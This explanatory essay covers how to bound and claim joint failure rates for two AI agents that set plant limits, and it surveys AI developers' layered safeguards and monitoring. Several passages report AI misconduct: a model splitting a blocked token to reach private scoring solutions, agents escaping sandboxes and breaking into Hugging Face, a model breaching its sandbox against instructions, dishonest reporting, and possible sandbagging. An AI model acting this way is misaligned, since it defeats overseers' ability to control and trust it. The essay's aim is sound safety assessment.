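$$\sum_{i=0}^{40} \binom{5000}{i}\, u^i (1-u)^{5000-i} = 0.05.$$

Solving this gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.04%. The earlier formula for failure-free tests is the special case in which the count is zero. At the upper bound, the second agent cuts the failure rate by slightly less than half, so the operator could reasonably claim that it roughly halves the rate.

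### What if they never fail together?

Suppose each agent still fails on 100 tasks, but they never fail on the same one. The 95% upper bound on their joint failure rate is 0.06%, still above the 0.04% that the operator would get by multiplying their individual failure rates. Two agents that failed independently would produce this result about one time in seven, so it is only weak evidence that these agents do better than independence.

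| Joint failures in 5,000 tasks | Observed joint rate | 95% upper bound | Improvement at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8% | 1.04% | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.34% | 6 times |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.13% | 16 times |
| 0 | 0% | 0.06% | 33 times |

The row with two joint failures shows exactly the number expected under independence, yet its upper bound is about three times the 0.04% obtained by multiplying the two agents' failure rates. To support 0.04% with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 7,500 tasks without a joint failure. A pair with a true joint failure rate of 0.04% would achieve that only 5% of the time, so to have a good chance of passing, the agents would have to fail together considerably less often than independent agents would.

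These bounds also depend on having 5,000 separate tasks. Suppose engineers wrote only 500 and made ten versions of each by changing the names of the equipment. If an agent always handles all ten versions the same way, the 40 joint failures amount to 4 in 500. The observed rate is still 0.8%, but the upper bound rises to 1.8%. With no joint failures, the bound would be 0.6% instead of 0.06%.

### What counts as a failure?

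*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. For the plant's agents, the context might be changes to pressure, temperature and flow limits while the plant runs at steady power. The plant should lock the agents out at other times, because otherwise somebody will eventually use them for a start-up, which they haven't been tested for.

The operator also has to decide whether two different wrong answers count as a joint failure. Suppose both agents wrote the same wrong change on 30 of the 40 tasks and different wrong changes on the other 10. The comparison program would let the 30 matching changes through. It would stop the other 10, along with the 120 tasks on which only one agent failed, and an engineer would have to review them.

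The operator should report both counts but base the bound on all 40, because whether two changes match depends on how the comparison program works. If somebody later sets it to ignore differences of up to 5 bar, wrong limits of 150 and 153 bar will match, and some of the 10 will get through.

An agent can also produce the right answer in an unacceptable way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how one of the company's models tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the computers that scored it. When a scanner blocked an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them as the program ran. Each step can look acceptable on its own, so testers need to judge the whole sequence and count unauthorised actions as failures.

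Testers should also count an agent's attempts that something else stopped. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* makes this point about AI developers' incident reports. It matters even more for a joint failure rate, because if testers record an agent's mistake only when nothing else catches it, nobody can work out how often the other protection fails.

### A register of shared causes

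The operator should keep a register of everything that could make both agents fail, from their base models to the task specification. Each entry should show whether the agents share that item, what evidence there is of its effect, and who is responsible for updating the entry.

Suppose engineers trace 25 of the 40 joint failures to one outdated manual and replace it. The operator needs to test the agents again with the new manual before claiming a lower joint failure rate. Subtracting the 25 failures would give a rate of 15 in 5,000, or 0.3%, but the new manual may contain mistakes of its own, and the agents may still find some of the same tasks difficult for another reason.

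A register can also miss causes, such as whatever linked the two near-identical models in Kim and colleagues' study. A short register is therefore weak evidence that two agents share little.

### Who runs the test?

An operator who tries many pairs of agents and reports the best one will overstate that pair's reliability. A pair that fails together on 0.06% of tasks has a 5% chance of completing 5,000 tasks without a joint failure. If the operator tries 20 such pairs on separate sets of tasks, the chance that at least one pair has no joint failures is 64%. The operator should therefore choose the pair on one set of tasks and have an outside assessor test it on a second set that the operator has not seen.

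The assessor also needs enough access to check the register, which is hard to arrange because the models' developers hold much of the information. A recent pilot at OpenAI is encouraging but limited. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. The organisations can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

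One of the four, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

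An assessor of the plant's agents would need similar rights, including permission to publish the number of joint failures. If a developer refuses to disclose a model's training data, the assessor can still test the pair, but the register should list shared training data as unknown rather than absent.

### When the claim stops applying

The claim should lapse if anybody changes either model, its instructions or tools, the plant documents, the simulator or the comparison program. It should also lapse if somebody discovers a problem that undermines the evidence. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports a similar idea in OpenAI's guidelines for training its models, which call for a plan to pause all affected training immediately if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case.

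The operator also has to watch for failures while the agents are in use. The operator can easily see when the agents disagree, but gets no warning when they make the same mistake. If they start to disagree less often, they may have improved or started making the same mistakes.

Engineers therefore need to check some matching changes before the plant installs them. Suppose they check 500 at random every three months. If the joint failure rate were at its upper bound of 1.04%, they would expect to find about 5 wrong changes, and the chance of finding 10 or more would be below 5%. Finding 10 would be a good reason to withdraw the claim, although they should investigate every wrong change they find.

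### What protects people if both agents fail?

At a joint failure rate of about 1 in 100, people need protection that does not depend on either agent. For a pressure limit, this could be the plant's mechanical relief valve, as long as the agents cannot interfere with it.

AI developers can build backups too. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a control at OpenAI that stops further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built it into the computers that run the models, so it works even if a research project's own shutdown mechanism doesn't. This is sensible, but somebody or something has to give the command, so the control won't be triggered if the monitoring system misses the problem. A relief valve responds directly to the pressure, so it works even if nobody notices that the agents have made a mistake.

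### A model claim

Using the result with 40 joint failures, the operator could write:

> Agents A and B, in the versions listed in the test report, both failed on 40 of 5,000 separate tasks, which the assessor drew at random from the plant's requests over the past year. With 95% confidence, both agents fail on no more than 1.04% of such tasks. The operator estimates that adding the second agent roughly halves the failure rate, and does not claim that the agents fail independently. The tasks were changes to pressure, temperature and flow limits while the plant ran at steady power. The plant locks out both agents during start-up, shutdown and emergencies. An agent failed if it wrote a change that a qualified engineer would reject, attempted anything it had no permission to do, or did not finish within 30 minutes. On 30 tasks, both agents wrote the same wrong change, which the comparison program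 would have let through. The agents share the plant's manuals, its simulator and the wording of each request. An outdated manual contributed to 25 joint failures, and the operator has not yet tested the agents with a corrected one. The developers have not said whether the models learned from the same data. The claim lapses if anybody changes a model, its instructions or tools, the manuals, the simulator or the comparison program, or if engineers find 10 or more wrong changes in a random check of 500 matching ones. If both agents set a pressure limit too high, a mechanical relief valve opens at 120 bar, and the agents cannot change the valve, its alarm or its maintenance schedule. The plant has no equivalent backup for temperature and flow limits, so an engineer approves every change to those.

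If the test had found no joint failures, the operator could replace 1.04% with 0.06% but would still need the rest of the claim.

The claim is modest. A failure rate of 1.04% is slightly worse than 1 in 100, so it falls in the SIL 1 range, and the agents would have to meet the other requirements of IEC 61508 to get even that rating. But an engineer can see from the claim what to fix, starting with the manual.

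### What AI developers say about layered safeguards

AI developers often rely on several safeguards around one model. For example, training may make a model less likely to misbehave, while a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) limits what it can reach. Either safeguard may be enough to prevent harm, so the developer needs to know how often the two fail together, just as an operator with two channels does.

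Developers have only recently begun to make formal safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could argue that current models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For much more dangerous models, they could argue that effective safeguards are in place or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. The paper describes the methods as still at an early stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that new safety practices for advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management, or may even undermine it.

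On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of the models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

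Under the guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward a model for cheating, attack their own sandboxes with models from the training run to find weaknesses, and pause a run automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. According to 卜, another team member must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report, and any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run.

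Neither account mentions a measured rate at which the safeguards fail together, or an assumption that they fail independently. As reported, the guidelines mostly don't address whether the safeguards are independent. The dissenting report would be a good place to examine this. Its author could look for a single weakness that would let a model both escape the sandbox and hide the escape from the monitors.

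A model's own abilities can be that weakness. Anthropic, another AI developer, has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that, as far as its developers can tell, might be able to deliberately do badly in capability tests and undermine monitoring. The tests and the monitoring could then both fail for the same reason, and adding up their separate strengths would overstate the protection.

OpenAI's other statements are mainly qualitative. In August 2026 it described monitoring, alignment (training a model to act as people intend) and security as reinforcing one another, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company says it uses four layers so that it depends less on any one of them, and evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient. That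 is the right thing to evaluate, but to check the result, an assessor would need to know how often one layer fails when another has already failed.

OpenAI has some evidence of this kind. In July 2026, agents in one of its tests escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, another model reached the internet through a network fault. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

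In both cases the monitoring worked after the sandbox had failed, which is much more informative than testing the monitors on invented mistakes. But two successes out of two are very little evidence. Even if the cases were a random sample of escapes, the monitors could miss up to 78% of escapes at 95% confidence. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, so the replay was not a fresh test. The count also leaves out any escapes that nobody noticed.

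OpenAI also checks its first layer of monitoring by sampling. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* says that simple classifiers screen a model's activity, and that a random 5% of what they pass goes to another AI model for review. (Activity from the most advanced training runs skips the screening and goes straight to the reviewer.) Suppose the classifiers pass 100,000 pieces of activity, and further review of the 5,000 in the sample finds 5 real problems. The classifiers have then probably missed about 100. The true number could be much higher if the reviewer misses the same kinds of problems as the classifiers, because the sample would not reveal them. To measure those, OpenAI would have to plant known problems or replay more real incidents.

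The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore how to use tests of safeguards to estimate the remaining risk, including how well the safeguards work together. If they publish counts of how often safeguards fail together, regulators will have much better evidence than a list of safeguards.

### Do test results carry over to real use?

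One objection to the model claim is that the test tasks may not represent real work. OpenAI accepts in its July post that test conditions never perfectly match actual use. It learned this when employees began using a model that could work on its own for very long periods.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service. It instead followed the instructions in the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post to GitHub, a website for sharing code. To do this, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, so tests on them could have made the sandbox look stronger than it was.

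The effect on a joint failure rate can be large. Suppose 5% of the plant's real tasks are of a kind that the test left out, and both agents fail on a fifth of them. The joint failure rate in use is then

$$0.95 \times 0.8\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.76\%,$$

which is more than twice the measured rate and well above the upper bound. If the operator knows nothing about how the agents handle a share $m$ of the tasks, the cautious bound is $(1-m)u + m$. Even if $m$ is only 1%, the bound rises from 1.04% to about 2%.

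This is a good reason to restrict the agents to the kinds of task in the test, and to start with limited use under close supervision. It does not justify going back to multiplying the two separate failure rates, because the operator would measure those rates on the same unrepresentative tasks and would also have to assume that the failures are independent.

### What if the agents recognise the test?

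Agents may also be more careful when they can tell they are being tested. Both agents could respond to the same clue, such as an unrealistic equipment name, so the measured joint failure rate might be much too low. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress.

An operator can mix test tasks into ordinary work and compare the agents' failure rates there with their rates in the formal test. If each agent fails on 2% of tasks in the formal test but 4% in ordinary work, the claim should lapse, even if nobody has yet seen more joint failures. Individual failures are more common than joint ones, so a rise in them can be detected sooner.

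Comparing rates is unlikely to expose an agent that misbehaves only rarely. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will look for signs that models could work covertly against their developers, but no test of 5,000 ordinary tasks can rule out such behavior. To guard against it, the operator has to rely on limiting what the agents can do and on backups they cannot change.

### Is it practical to retest every new version?

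AI companies release new models so often that a claim could lapse before the operator benefits from it. Carrying the old result over to a new model would be risky, because newer models are not always better behaved. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in internal tests. thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model was less honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

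Rerunning the tests need not take long. If each task takes five minutes and 100 copies of an agent run at once, 5,000 tasks take about four hours. Engineers will need much longer to judge the results, but they can keep using the old versions in the meantime if the developers still provide them. They can also run a new version alongside the old one without letting the new one change anything.

If only one agent changes, the operator can reuse the other agent's results on the same tasks. But if the same tasks are used many times, somebody will probably tune an agent to them, so the assessor should keep a supply of fresh tasks for the final test.

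### Could strict limits discourage useful diversity?

If regulators gave no credit for a second agent, an operator might save money by using only one. In the example, that would mean 100 failures in 5,000 tasks instead of 40. A claim based on joint testing partly avoids this problem, because the operator gets credit for the improvement the test supports. An operator who doesn't want to pay for the test can still add a second agent as an extra precaution, as Airbus did with the dissimilar software on the A320.

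The objection is stronger for small operators. A company that can afford to judge only 500 tasks might see 4 joint failures, the same observed rate of 0.8%. The upper bound on its joint failure rate would be 1.8%, barely better than one agent's 2%. Several companies could pool their results if they used the same agent versions for similar tasks with the same documents and tools. Otherwise, a small company might do better to spend the money on a device that rejects unsafe settings, because it can test the device without counting how often two agents fail together.
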